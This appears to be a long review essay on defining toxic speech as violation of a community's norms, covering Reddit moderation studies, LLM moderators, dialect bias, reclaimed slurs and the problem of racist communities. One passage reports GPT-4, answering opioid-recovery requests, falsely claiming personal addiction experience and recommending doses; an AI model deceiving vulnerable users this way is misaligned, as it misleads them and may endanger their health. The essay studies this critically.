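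A model that simulates replies could in principle predict what an absent person would say, but if it is trained on real replies, it learns mostly from the people who wrote them. If the women on the cycling forum never answer sexist posts, the model has no examples of their reactions. It might still imitate them convincingly, based on what other women have written elsewhere, but researchers would have to ask the forum's members whether the imitation was accurate.

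### Testing the CSF without PONOS

The current version of Berezin and colleagues' paper omits both PONOS and the Reddit experiment. Dropping the metric was sensible, because a negative reply is weak evidence of either a perceived violation or stress. But it also means the F1 of 0.69 isn't evidence for the CSF, because that score measures how well the model predicted something the framework no longer uses.

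Berezin and colleagues require a good account of toxicity to treat it as dependent on context, so researchers could test a CSF-based detector by keeping a message the same and changing its surroundings. For example, "Nice one, idiot" might appear once between old friends and once under a newcomer's first post. Readers would rate ν and σ in each case, and the detector would have to predict how much the ratings changed, which a classifier that sees only the message text could not do.

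They also want a definition that still applies when someone rewords a message. Researchers could write several versions of an insult, including some without any rude words, and keep the versions that readers rate alike. A good detector should give those versions similar scores. Researchers should use this test together with the context test, because a detector could pass this one by giving every message a score of 0.3, or appear sensitive to context by changing its scores at random.

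The same post could go to several groups of readers, such as the regular members, women and moderators of the cycling forum. The detector would have to predict each group's ratings separately, since it could get *T* right while being wrong about every group. If it predicted 0.30 for regular members, 0.30 for women and 0.28 for moderators, it would closely match the equal-exposure score of 0.29 but fail to predict that one group would react seriously.

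Researchers would also have to check that ν and σ are different quantities. People should report high stress but almost no violation when a bank refuses them a mortgage, and a serious violation but almost no stress when a stranger has bad table manners. If readers who are upset always report a violation too, the two questions measure much the same thing and multiplying the answers adds little.

The hardest test would be whether the combined score predicts important outcomes better than a simpler question does. Researchers could ask one sample of Wikipedia editors to rate the messages on their talk pages for ν and σ, ask another sample only "how toxic was this?", and count the days each editor was active over the next 100 days. If the single question predicted who stopped editing just as well, Wikipedia would have little practical reason to use the formula.

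## Learning a community's norms from its moderators

Moderators' deletions, like replies, record how people react to broken norms. Moderators delete comments that break a forum's rules, and each deletion is a sanction that researchers can count. Reddit is especially useful because volunteers moderate each of its communities, or subreddits, and can add their own rules to the site's general ones. Researchers can therefore compare many groups that use the same software but have different norms.

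### Norms that all, some or one community enforces

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet’s Hidden Rules*, made the first large comparison of this kind. From May 2016 to March 2017, they saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They discarded replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete everything below an offending comment regardless of its content. This left 2.8 million removed comments from 100 communities.

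For each community, the researchers trained a classifier on the removed comments and an equal number that moderators had left up. They then ran every classifier on all 2.8 million comments to estimate whether moderators in other communities would have removed the same comment. For example, they ran a comment removed from r/science through the classifiers for r/nba, r/politics and all the other communities.

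The researchers took a comment as a sign of a *macro* norm, which nearly all the communities enforce, if at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted that moderators would remove it. To find *meso* norms, they grouped communities whose classifiers made similar predictions and looked for comments that most classifiers in a group, but few outside it, flagged for removal. A *micro* norm belongs to a single community. Three annotators then read samples of the comments and described the norm each set seemed to break.

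They identified 8 macro norms, 21 meso norms and 15 micro norms. The macro norms prohibit personal attacks and racist, homophobic and misogynistic slurs, but also pornographic links and criticism of moderators. Some meso norms prohibit personal anecdotes, comments that only say thank you, and Wikipedia links used to support an argument. A micro norm on r/askscience prohibits explaining new discoveries with high-school science. Another, on r/BlackPeopleTwitter, where Berezin and colleagues later tested PONOS, prohibits merely agreeing with someone.

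The macro norms give the norm-violation definition some support, since most of them cover speech that people readily call toxic. But hostility towards Muslims and immigrants violated only a meso norm, shared by r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool. If a remark is toxic only where it breaks an accepted norm, and removals show which norms a community accepts, such hostility would have been acceptable on most of Reddit.

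The micro norms are less certain than the macro norms. The classifiers had an average F1 of 0.71, so they made many mistakes. A few mistakes hardly matter when 96 classifiers agree. But the researchers looked for micro norms in comments that one classifier flagged and the other 99 didn't, and that one classifier may be wrong. The annotators also couldn't work out which norm had been broken in 32 of the 100 sets of comments examined across all three levels.

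### What moderators say they are enforcing

Chandrasekharan and colleagues had to infer why moderators removed a comment. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, used removals that moderators had explained. They collected moderators' replies to removed comments and kept those that quoted a rule or cited its number, as in "this comment violates Rule 2". They recovered the removed comments and the surrounding conversations from an archive. Their dataset, NormVio, contains 20,137 removed comments from about 3,200 communities and 31,875 comments that stayed up in the same discussions.

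Only 55% of the removed comments broke rules against incivility or hate speech. The rest included harassment and trolling, but also spam, bad formatting, spoilers and off-topic remarks. Perspective missed 42% of all violations, even after Park and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each type of rule. This is a serious gap for moderators who want help enforcing all their rules, but it is weak evidence that Perspective is bad at detecting toxicity, because some violations, such as a missing tag, aren't toxic.

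Park and colleagues also trained their own classifiers and gave some of them the community's name or the earlier conversation along with the comment. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.79 across all types of rule, about 50% higher than methods that ignored context. The community's name helped more than the conversation did.

Part of the improvement came from the classifiers learning which rule each community's moderators would cite for an insult, rather than whether they would allow it. The community's name helped most with harassment, where it corrected 154 false alarms. In 106 of those cases, the comment had broken a rule against incivility instead. For example, r/classicwow, a forum about the game *World of Warcraft*, had no separate rule about harassment, and its moderators removed a comment calling someone a "stupid idiot" under the rule about being civil.

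### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Moderators often apply standards that are more specific than their published rules. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to recover these standards from the 2016 and 2017 comment removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected. For each community, they trained a model that splits a comment into two pieces, scores each piece and combines the scores to predict removal. Because the pieces can be very short, the model learns to score single phrases. They then scored the same list of phrases for every community.

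On r/politics, for example, "Russian" scored 0.96, compared with an average of 0.56 elsewhere, because people there used the word to accuse one another of being Russian spies. The resulting word list is tailored to one community and shows which words tend to accompany removal, but someone still has to read the comments to find out why.

Kim and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether moderators would delete a comment, and compared its answers with those of classifiers trained on a community's removals. The table gives the F1 scores.

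| Classifier | Average of 97 communities | r/fantasyfootball |
|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on the community's removals | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ChatGPT, given the community's name | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| ChatGPT, given its name and written rules | 0.68 | 0.48 |

On r/fantasyfootball, where people discuss imaginary teams of real players, phrases such as "should I use" strongly predicted removal, probably because the written rules forbid separate threads about one's own team. Giving ChatGPT the rules improved its performance there, but it still did much worse than the trained model.

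On average, the written rules didn't help ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT already recognises common violations such as insults and spam, while the rules leave out the more specific criteria. On r/Games, for instance, moderators often removed criticism of game companies, which no general rule about civility or quality clearly forbids. ChatGPT may also have been given newer rules than the ones the moderators were applying. The removals are from 2016 and 2017, but the researchers got the rules through Reddit's programming interface, which normally supplies the current ones.

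Some of the hidden criteria seem to protect the moderators. In 16% of the communities, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments containing the word "mod". To see what classifiers learn from this, Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them. Of 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50 comments. The moderators' removals show that they will punish a remark, but that alone doesn't make the rule against it a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because the members may think the remark was fair.

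Communities also differ in which insults they tolerate. Kim and colleagues sorted personal attacks into nine kinds. Direct insults to someone's intelligence had the highest average score, 0.84, while intrusive advice scored 0.57. In one community, only intrusive advice scored much lower than usual, possibly because its members come for advice. Unlike a single cut-off for toxicity, a definition based on each group's norms can account for that difference.

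### Why removals are an unreliable record

Moderators don't read every comment. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that 6.25% of Reddit comments in 2016 broke norms shared across the site, and that moderators removed one in twenty of these. By 2020 they were removing one in ten. A researcher who treated every surviving comment as acceptable would therefore mislabel the great majority of violations. The paper also found that moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political comments, misogyny and vulgarity. This may show what moderators minded most, or just what was easiest to find.

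Other removals are mistakes. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million approvals and removals made over five years in 24 communities that publish their moderation logs. About one in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which one moderator removed a comment and another approved it. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a person last, usually to restore what the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a ban on transgender topics searched for "tren". Chandrasekharan and colleagues couldn't tell bots' removals from people's, so their classifiers may have learned from errors like this.

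Moderators remove some comments for reasons unrelated to what the comments say. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole conversation under review. A friendly remark can be removed along with a fight elsewhere in the thread.

People disagreed with one another, especially about trolling, where they had to guess what someone intended. Alipour and colleagues gave six LLMs a community's name, description and rules, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove a comment. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals) of 0.61 on cases people had decided without dispute and 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed. Random guessing would score about 0.5, because the test contained equal numbers of approvals and removals.

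Llama 70B is an old model, and newer ones may do better on the clear cases. But Alipour and colleagues counted the last decision as the right answer, and in disputed cases that decision can depend on which moderator happens to be online. When it does, even a perfect understanding of the community's norms wouldn't be enough to predict it.

### Classifiers that read the rules

A classifier trained on moderators' removals learns their habits as well as their norms, including habits they would like to drop. Developers can avoid this by using an LLM judge that reads a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two free models built for this, which give their reasoning with each verdict. For example, a gaming forum could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating.

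This suits a definition of toxicity that depends on a group's norms. Moderators could put the photography forum's rule, "criticise the picture, not the person who took it", in the policy, along with examples of borderline comments. They could also read the model's written reasoning to check whether it had interpreted the rule correctly, although OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain made-up content.

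The hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The 120b model scored 46.3%, slightly ahead of the much bigger gpt-5-thinking at 43.2%. These scores understate how often the models were right on a single policy, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of eight policies, with independent errors, would get all eight right only 43% of the time. On ToxicChat, a set of messages people sent to a chatbot, the 120b model had an F1 of 0.79.

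OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reads a written policy, and that reading the policy for every message is slow and expensive. In its own products, it uses small classifiers to select the messages that need closer attention. A forum could do the same, but any abuse the small classifier missed would never reach the model that applies the forum's rules.

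A classifier that reads a written policy also depends on the quality of that policy. Some rules give it little guidance, such as "don't be a dick", which *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) quotes from a subreddit. For that study, three people sorted a sample of Reddit rules into 12 types. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best of three LLMs chose the majority's answer 67% of the time. Readers who can't always agree on a rule's type will probably also disagree about who has broken it.

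### How well LLMs predict norms

Where nobody has written a good policy, a developer might rely on what an LLM has already learned about acceptable behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations into 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. A group of 555 Americans rated how appropriate some of these were from 0 to 9, and LLMs estimated the average rating for each. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings, and GPT-5's were closer than those of 97.8% of participants.

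The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while the participants gave their own ratings. Someone from a family that swears constantly may rate cursing at dinner as fine and still know that most people wouldn't. Strimling and colleagues reply that people judging appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. Even so, it would be fairer to ask people to predict the average too. The models also made some strange errors. For example, GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 for reading in church, while people rated it at 6.43, perhaps because the people were thinking of Bibles and hymn books.

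LLMs are much worse at predicting how norms differ between groups. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four LLMs' estimates with survey results for 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Asking in the local language helped only modestly.

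If the same weakness applies to online communities, an LLM would underestimate how much the norms of a blunt forum differ from those of a gentle one. Eriksson and colleagues didn't test this. Online communities might be easier for LLMs in one respect, since much of what their members write is public and may be in the models' training data.

Predicting how people react to a broken norm is even harder. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that open-source LLMs overestimated how much people gossip about a violator, by up to 66% when the two were only acquaintances. The models also overestimated observers' anger, while real people mostly preferred restraint. A program that simulates replies to a post, as in the PONOS experiment, could therefore predict more outrage than the post would get.

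An LLM can also agree fairly well with people and still give a false picture of a community. Yue found that Claude Haiku's ratings agreed with the human raters' slightly better than those of Gemma, Google's open model, but Haiku's ratings, unlike Gemma's, showed the false rise in toxicity deeper in threads. Haiku also over-flagged "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, even when the prompt used each forum's own question. A researcher who used Haiku to compare communities might conclude that an advice forum, where people constantly write "you should", breaks more norms than a news forum.

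Yue's remedy is to have people label a sample of the comments and use their labels to correct the LLM's. In the simplest version, suppose an LLM flags 22% of a forum's comments for incivility. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 200 and people flag 120, so it overstates the rate by 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the forum is 14%. In Yue's tests, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the false rise in Haiku's labels.

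### Following a norm and doing harm

Judging a message by a community's norms can also miss harm that comes from following them. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied five subreddits for people recovering from opioid addiction. They identified the norms by reading the 42 written rules, comparing upvoted and downvoted replies, and reviewing 61 papers about online support. GPT-4 then answered 17,341 old requests for help, and another LLM judged whether each answer followed each norm. The researchers checked a small sample of these judgements against human labels.

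About 94% of the answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 respected people's anonymity, but only 5% cited a source, and 35% broke the norm against prescriptive advice, for example by recommending doses. Newer models may behave differently.

The more lasting finding is that GPT-4 sometimes followed a community norm by making up personal experience. Members value replies from people who have been through addiction themselves, and about 30% of GPT-4's answers falsely claimed such experience. One answer began, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself," referring to the medication Suboxone. A reader who believed this might feel comforted and would perceive no violation, so the CSF score would be zero. But the reader might also trust the answer's advice about doses, which could be dangerous.

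Votes are also limited evidence of norms. *VASTU* (2026) tests whether language models can distinguish a community's top 5% of comments by votes from those in the bottom 70%, and concludes that they struggle. But the bottom 70% includes many comments that nobody objected to. A model could fail this test because it can't recognise an unusually good joke, and still correctly identify the comments that break a rule.

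### Breaking a rule without being toxic

Thanking someone on r/videos, citing Wikipedia and using the wrong tag can all break a community's norms. The CSF excludes most cases like these because it requires stress, but moderation logs don't record how anyone felt. A removal is therefore rough evidence that someone perceived a violation, but it doesn't show whether the violation caused stress.

Researchers could keep only the removals that involve how people treat one another, such as those for incivility, harassment and hate speech in NormVio. This would probably produce a useful dataset, but they would have to decide which rules are about toxicity before using the data to define it. An insult and a missing tag both break a norm, so the distinction between them would come mainly from that earlier decision.

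Asking readers how stressed they were would make this decision unnecessary, but it would also count as toxic some comments that most people would call thoughtless. For example, a member of a television forum might carelessly reveal how a series ends. The comment would meet both of the CSF's conditions, because it breaks a rule that nearly everyone there accepts and may upset hundreds of readers more than a mild insult to one of them would.

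## When communities have different norms

If toxic speech is speech that violates a group's norms, the same comment can be toxic in one group and fine in another. For example, revealing how a series ends breaks the rules on a television forum but hardly anywhere else. Critics can raise three objections to this definition. In practice, a detector may judge one group's speech by another group's norms. When several groups share a space, someone has to decide whose norms count. The most serious objection is that some groups accept racism, so racist speech breaks none of their norms and would not count as toxic there.

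### Judging one group by another's norms

The best-known case of a detector applying the wrong norms involves African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that tweets with features of the dialect tended to get higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or came from someone who identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all five.

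Sap and colleagues blamed mislabelled tweets on annotators who didn't take dialect into account. When they told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive. That suggests the annotators had been using the wrong standard, though some may have become reluctant to criticise a Black speaker. To find out whether the new labels were right, researchers would have to ask people who speak the dialect.

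Those classifiers are now old, and a developer can instead describe a community to an LLM judge in one sentence. However, Eriksson and colleagues found that LLMs tend to underestimate how much norms differ between societies. Berezin and colleagues complain that many detectors handle several languages but keep the assumptions of one culture. In some places, swearing is a sign of friendship, and a mildly disrespectful remark to a teacher or grandparent is worse than an obscenity.

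This version of the objection helps the norm-violation definition. If annotators judged tweets by norms that the writers and their readers don't share, the definition explains why the labels were wrong, while Perspective's doesn't because it fails to specify by whose standard a comment is "rude". But a detector using the norm-violation definition has to identify which norms apply, which is difficult when people who seem to form one group may not agree on any.

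*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* shows how much people disagree about what is toxic. In the study, 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. This figure exaggerates everyday disagreement because the researchers deliberately included more comments of the kind that had divided people in a pilot. The raters also saw each comment without the conversation around it, so some of them probably guessed at different contexts.

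Some of the disagreement was related to participants' identity and experience. The odds that someone would call a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who hadn't. If other participants flagged 30% of comments, for example, odds 1.64 times as high would mean that LGBTQ+ participants flagged about 41%. The largest difference was in religion, where people who considered it very important had 1.84 times the odds of those who considered it unimportant. Racial and ethnic minorities differed only slightly from other participants (1.13 times the odds), and men and women didn't differ significantly. Devout and LGBTQ+ participants may well have flagged different comments, in which case making a detector stricter wouldn't be enough to satisfy both groups.

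The researchers then adjusted Perspective's cut-off. Using a separate cut-off for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while using one for each person improved it by 86% on average. Much of the disagreement was therefore between people in the same demographic group, so it is risky to treat "women" or "Black readers" as a single audience. Members of a forum may agree more than members of a demographic group, since they have learned the same rules.

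In 2024, Aida Davani and colleagues published offensiveness ratings of about 4,500 English sentences from more than 4,000 people in 21 countries. The ratings varied substantially between regions, and part of the variation reflected the raters' moral values.

Toxicity scores can also mislead moderators when a community's norms differ from the detector's. *Needling Through the Threads* (Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) had ten Reddit moderators try a tool that highlights comments with high toxicity scores. Eight found the toxicity features useful, so a detector with the wrong norms can still save work. But six said such detectors misinterpret their communities' language. One, who moderates a forum about a game, said "toxic" phrases can be praise there. Another said the tool misinterpreted emotional talk about sport.

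Moderators constantly changed the tool's cut-off, but a cut-off can't correct this kind of error. Suppose the compliment "that shot was disgusting, you absolute animal" scores 0.8 and the insult "nobody here wants you on the team" scores 0.4. Any cut-off low enough to flag the insult will also flag the compliment.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge than gaming slang because the rule depends on who is speaking. Slurs can also appear in academic discussions or when someone quotes one to appeal a moderator's decision.

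Detectors that ignore the speaker can badly misjudge these cases. Drag queens often greet one another with words that would be insults from anyone else. Thiago Dias Oliva, Dennys Antonialli and Alessandra Gomes (2021) ran the tweets of well-known drag queens through Perspective and found that some of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white supremacists, who can express contempt without offensive words.

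The norm-violation definition gives the right result for the drag queens, because their greetings break no rule among the people they address. But applying it depends on whether the speaker belongs to the group, and on an anonymous forum a detector could only guess someone's sexuality from their other posts. Berezin and colleagues advise against inferring protected characteristics unless this is necessary and justified. This is sound advice, because a program that guesses who is gay could do more damage than one that misreads a joke. Moderators can use safer clues, such as the kind of forum, what people say about themselves and how their friends reply, but they will sometimes punish an insider or excuse an outsider.

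Members of the group may also disagree about the word. A man who had "queer" shouted at him at school in the 1970s may hate to hear it from a 20-year-old who uses it with pride. Under the CSF, the word can be toxic for him and harmless to her friends. That description is accurate, but it doesn't settle whether a moderator should let her keep using the word in a forum she shares with him.

### Whose idea of proper speech?

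Most large platforms are shared in this way, and their users may not even agree about which norms are in force. *Norms of prejudice* (Alvarez-Benjumea, Winter and Zhang, 2024) analysed a 2020 survey in which about 4,600 Americans rated how offensive *most people* would find statements about nine groups, including Muslims, women and White people. White Republicans expected more disapproval of anti-White statements than non-White respondents did, by 0.36 standard deviations, while White Democrats expected almost the same amount as non-White respondents. For statements about Muslims, Hispanics and LGBTQ+ people, White Republicans expected less disapproval than everyone else, by a similar margin.

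This survey measured what Bicchieri calls normative expectations. Everyone was asked about "most people", so the respondents can't all have been right, though each may have been right about the people they know. On a forum where they all meet, "accepted norms" doesn't refer to one set of rules. Counting sanctions wouldn't identify one either, because the survey of 57 societies found that groups also differ in how they punish the same violation.

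Some critics think the word "toxic" hides this choice. Chronis (2026), in *NLP as language ideology*, argues that research on toxicity detection promotes a *language ideology*, a set of beliefs about what language is for and how a good speaker talks. Industry writing associates civil speech with health and reason, and toxic speech with emotion. On this view, the ideal speaker exchanges information calmly, as if in a well-run public debate.

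Chronis finds the same ideal in a dataset for "detoxification", the task of rewriting a toxic sentence politely while keeping its claims about the world. Suppose someone posts "Bitch, that dress is fucking EVERYTHING" under a friend's photograph, and a program changes it to "That dress is very nice." The new sentence keeps the opinion of the dress but loses the affection, the joke, and the signal that the two women are close enough to talk like this.

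Chronis concludes that toxicity detection may reinforce norms of "white maleness" and encourage the kind of user who is profitable for platforms. The studies of African American English support the claim about race, since they show that detectors penalise Black speakers, but the claim about men needs other evidence. The survey of 17,280 Americans found that male and female raters apply similar standards, which doesn't show whether detectors penalise women's speech more than men's.

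*Health and toxicity in content moderation* (Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie, 2023) uses interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups to examine what the medical metaphor does for the people who use it. According to a summary by Iyer (2024), *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation*, the moderators had no consistent definition of "toxic", which could describe a remark, a person or a whole group. A moderator from Mexico associated the word mainly with masculinity, and another knew it only from talk about romantic relationships. Some moderators rejected posts on a hunch that they would "go bad", and the word "toxic" made these hunches sound more impartial. The metaphor also benefits platforms, because diagnosing toxicity makes a company look like it is treating the problem rather than helping to cause it.

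Berezin and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that detectors become "instruments of exclusion" when they apply the majority's norms without disclosing it, and note that developers already choose norms whenever they choose a dataset or recruit annotators. The CSF requires developers to declare that choice. "This comment scored 0.7 with a panel of regular churchgoers" is much more honest than "this comment is 70% toxic" because it identifies the panel, so anyone who thinks churchgoers are the wrong panel can object.

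Declaring the norms doesn't justify them, however. The CSF also keeps some of the medical language that Gibson and colleagues distrust. Berezin and colleagues describe the long-term aim as "healthier discourse", and they prefer stress to rudeness partly because stress has a known biological basis. When churchgoers and teenagers argue about blasphemous jokes, they disagree about what people owe one another. Measuring everyone's heart rate can't show who is right about that, although it may show who is more upset.

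### A group that accepts racism

The moral objection doesn't depend on confusion about the norms. Suppose everyone knows a forum's rules perfectly well, and the rules allow racism.

Research on prejudice suggests that this is not just hypothetical. In a 2002 study by Christian Crandall, Amy Eshleman and Laurie O'Brien, participants rated their feelings about 105 groups, such as feminists, Black people, lazy people and drunk drivers. A separate set of participants rated how acceptable it was to feel negatively about each group, as Crandall and Mark White explain in Undark. The two sets of ratings matched almost perfectly. *Social norms and social influence* (McDonald and Crandall, 2015) gives the correlation as up to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match.

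Each data point in that correlation was a target of prejudice, such as drunk drivers, and the ratings came from one population. The study therefore found that people reported more dislike of the groups it was more acceptable to dislike, but it didn't compare tolerant communities with racist ones. The correlation also can't show whether norms shape feelings or the reverse, and a match between averages is weak evidence of how closely any one person conforms.

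An experiment gives better evidence that norms influence what people say. In *Reducing the Expression of Racial Prejudice*, people who overheard others accepting racism then expressed weaker antiracist opinions than people who overheard nothing. People who heard strongly antiracist views expressed stronger antiracist opinions than those who heard racism accepted, whether they answered publicly or privately.

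If people mostly express the prejudices that those around them accept, most prejudice will appear where it breaks no local norm. A detector based on local norms would catch the occasional racist remark on a tolerant forum but miss most of the racist remarks on a racist one.

The definition would also flag the wrong person. Suppose a member of a racist forum posts a joke about Black people, and another member replies, "That's racist. Stop posting this." The forum has an unwritten rule against such complaints. Under the 2023 wording, the reply is toxic because it contradicts an accepted norm and annoys people, but the joke isn't toxic because it contradicts no accepted norm. The 2026 wording gives the same result if the audience is the forum's members. The table multiplies invented ratings of perceived violation and stress.

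| Audience | The joke | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Black readers | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0 × 0.1 = 0 |

Philosophers have long made the same complaint about cultural relativism, the view that an act is right if one's society approves of it. James Rachels pointed out in *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986) that a reformer who challenges society's standards is always wrong on this view. The norm-violation definition has this consequence only if calling speech toxic implies that it is wrong.

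What people call racist may also depend on their group's norms, but contempt for Black people was just as unjustified in societies where nobody called it prejudice. McDonald and Crandall argue that people call a negative attitude a prejudice when its target is becoming more socially acceptable, as gay people have been. They don't use the word for hatred of child molesters, whom nearly everyone rejects. *We're tolerant and they're prejudiced* similarly proposes that people judge what is prejudiced by their own group's norms, so supporters of same-sex marriage see opponents as intolerant and themselves as tolerant. These claims are about when people use a label, so they don't show that whether something is racist depends on a community's norms.

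### Measuring without judging

Berezin and colleagues can answer the moral objection by saying that the CSF measures how people interpret speech, not whether they are right. A score of 0.40 for the objection would mean only that members saw a violation and were bothered by it, which is true. The moderator or the platform can then decide that the members deserved to be bothered.

Some people consider a comment toxic but wouldn't remove it. In a survey of 17,280 Americans, 30% of participants wouldn't have removed any of the comments they rated, and about a tenth of these people had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

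This reply is consistent and keeps the definition purely social, but it has serious drawbacks. Berezin and colleagues also present the score as an estimate of harm, so a reader will naturally take 0.01 to mean that the joke is nearly harmless. Many uses of a score also leave no room for a second judgement. A developer who removes every comment above 0.3 from a model's training text would keep the joke and delete the objection.

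Berezin and colleagues' advice to take special care with counterspeech and activism is sound because people who object to racism are usually right to do so. That is a moral judgement, and neither perceived violation nor stress gives any reason for the advice.

### Asking the people the speech is about

A developer could instead choose Black readers as the audience. The joke then scores 0.72 and the objection scores 0, which is the result most people would want.

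Researchers who recorded how Black readers react would still be measuring only social facts, but the choice to ask those readers rests on a moral standard. A racist forum's moderators could follow the CSF exactly, define their audience as their own members, and publish the opposite scores.

To prevent this, Berezin and colleagues could require every audience to include the people a message is about. But that rule would also apply to the objection, which is about the man who posted the joke, and he may be furious. If he rates the violation at 0.9 and his stress at 0.7, the objection scores 0.63 for him, not far below the joke's 0.72.

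Giving extra weight to vulnerable targets would separate the two cases, but people disagree about who is vulnerable. Many White Republicans in the survey by Alvarez-Benjumea and colleagues believed in a strong norm against insulting White people, and some would presumably ask for extra weight. A developer who refuses that request needs a view about which groups have suffered discrimination and why that matters. Such a view can be well supported by historical evidence, but it isn't a measurement of how an audience reacts.

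Choosing a comment's targets as its raters also doesn't guarantee a high toxicity score. In the survey of 17,280 Americans, people who had witnessed toxic content aimed at others were less likely to call a comment toxic. Black members of a mostly racist gaming forum may have heard so many racist jokes that they barely react to another one.

### Adding a moral standard

The definition could also count only violations of norms that deserve respect. The philosopher Liu requires a norm to be universalizable, so that both sides can have reason to accept it. This would exclude the forum's rule against complaining about racism, because Black readers have no reason to accept that rule. The joke would then violate a norm of equal respect, and the objection would not violate any norm that counts.

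Someone might claim to accept a racist norm no matter how it affected them. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a fanatical Nazi who sincerely agrees that he should be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. Liu can answer that such a person still has reason to reject the norm, even if he doesn't see it. But then someone has to judge what reasons people have, and a survey of their reactions can't settle that. The revised definition gives the right result for both the joke and the objection because it includes a moral test.

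Human-rights standards are more concrete. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The 2012 Rabat Plan of Action, which experts drew up under the United Nations human rights office, lists six factors to consider before treating speech as criminal incitement: context, the speaker's position, intent, content and form, reach, and likelihood of harm.

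A developer could use such a standard as a floor under the score:

T* = max(T, F)

*T* is the ordinary CSF score, and *F* is 1 if a message falls below the human-rights standard and 0 if it doesn't. A call to burn down a mosque would score 1 even on a forum where every member approved of it.

The Rabat test is deliberately hard to meet, because it concerns criminal law. A joke on a small forum by someone with no influence would almost certainly not count as incitement, so *F* would be 0 and the joke would keep its score of 0.01. The Council of Europe's 2022 recommendation on hate speech is broader and includes speech that denigrates people for characteristics such as race, so it would probably cover the joke. But the audience's norms and stress matter less as the floor gets broader, because the human-rights standard alone would decide most of the cases people worry about.

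Defenders of a purely social definition might say that human rights are global social norms. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. However, the United States joined with a reservation that Article 20 doesn't require it to restrict free speech, so even this norm isn't in force everywhere. Larger groups also don't always have better norms. Many powerful states once accepted slavery, and their agreement didn't make an abolitionist's pamphlet toxic. People who prefer the Covenant to a racist forum's rules do so because they think it is right, not because more governments have signed it.

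A floor can raise the score of a racist message, but it can't lower the score of a reply that objects to one, so "That's racist. Stop posting this" stays at 0.40. Article 19 of the Covenant, which protects freedom of expression, is a good reason to leave the reply up. But to lower its score, a developer would have to discount the members' annoyance on the grounds that their rule against complaining about racism is bad.

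## When norms change over time

A community's norms can differ as much from its own norms ten years earlier as from another group's norms today. Norms change when a word becomes ruder or more acceptable while still referring to the same thing, or when people grow more or less tolerant of a kind of speech, whatever words it uses. A word can also acquire a new meaning without any change in norms, although Berezin and colleagues first treated changes in meaning and changes in norms as the same.

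### "Nice" and changes of meaning

In 2023, Berezin and colleagues argued that norms of communication vary across time. For example, they wrote that "nice" should count as toxic in fourteenth-century letters because it meant "foolish" then.

The Wordorigins.org article *nice* (2023) traces the word through Norman French to the Latin *nescius*, "ignorant". According to the Anglo-Norman Dictionary's *Word of the month*, medieval writers used it to call people, actions and sayings silly. The meaning "pleasant" doesn't appear until the mid-eighteenth century.

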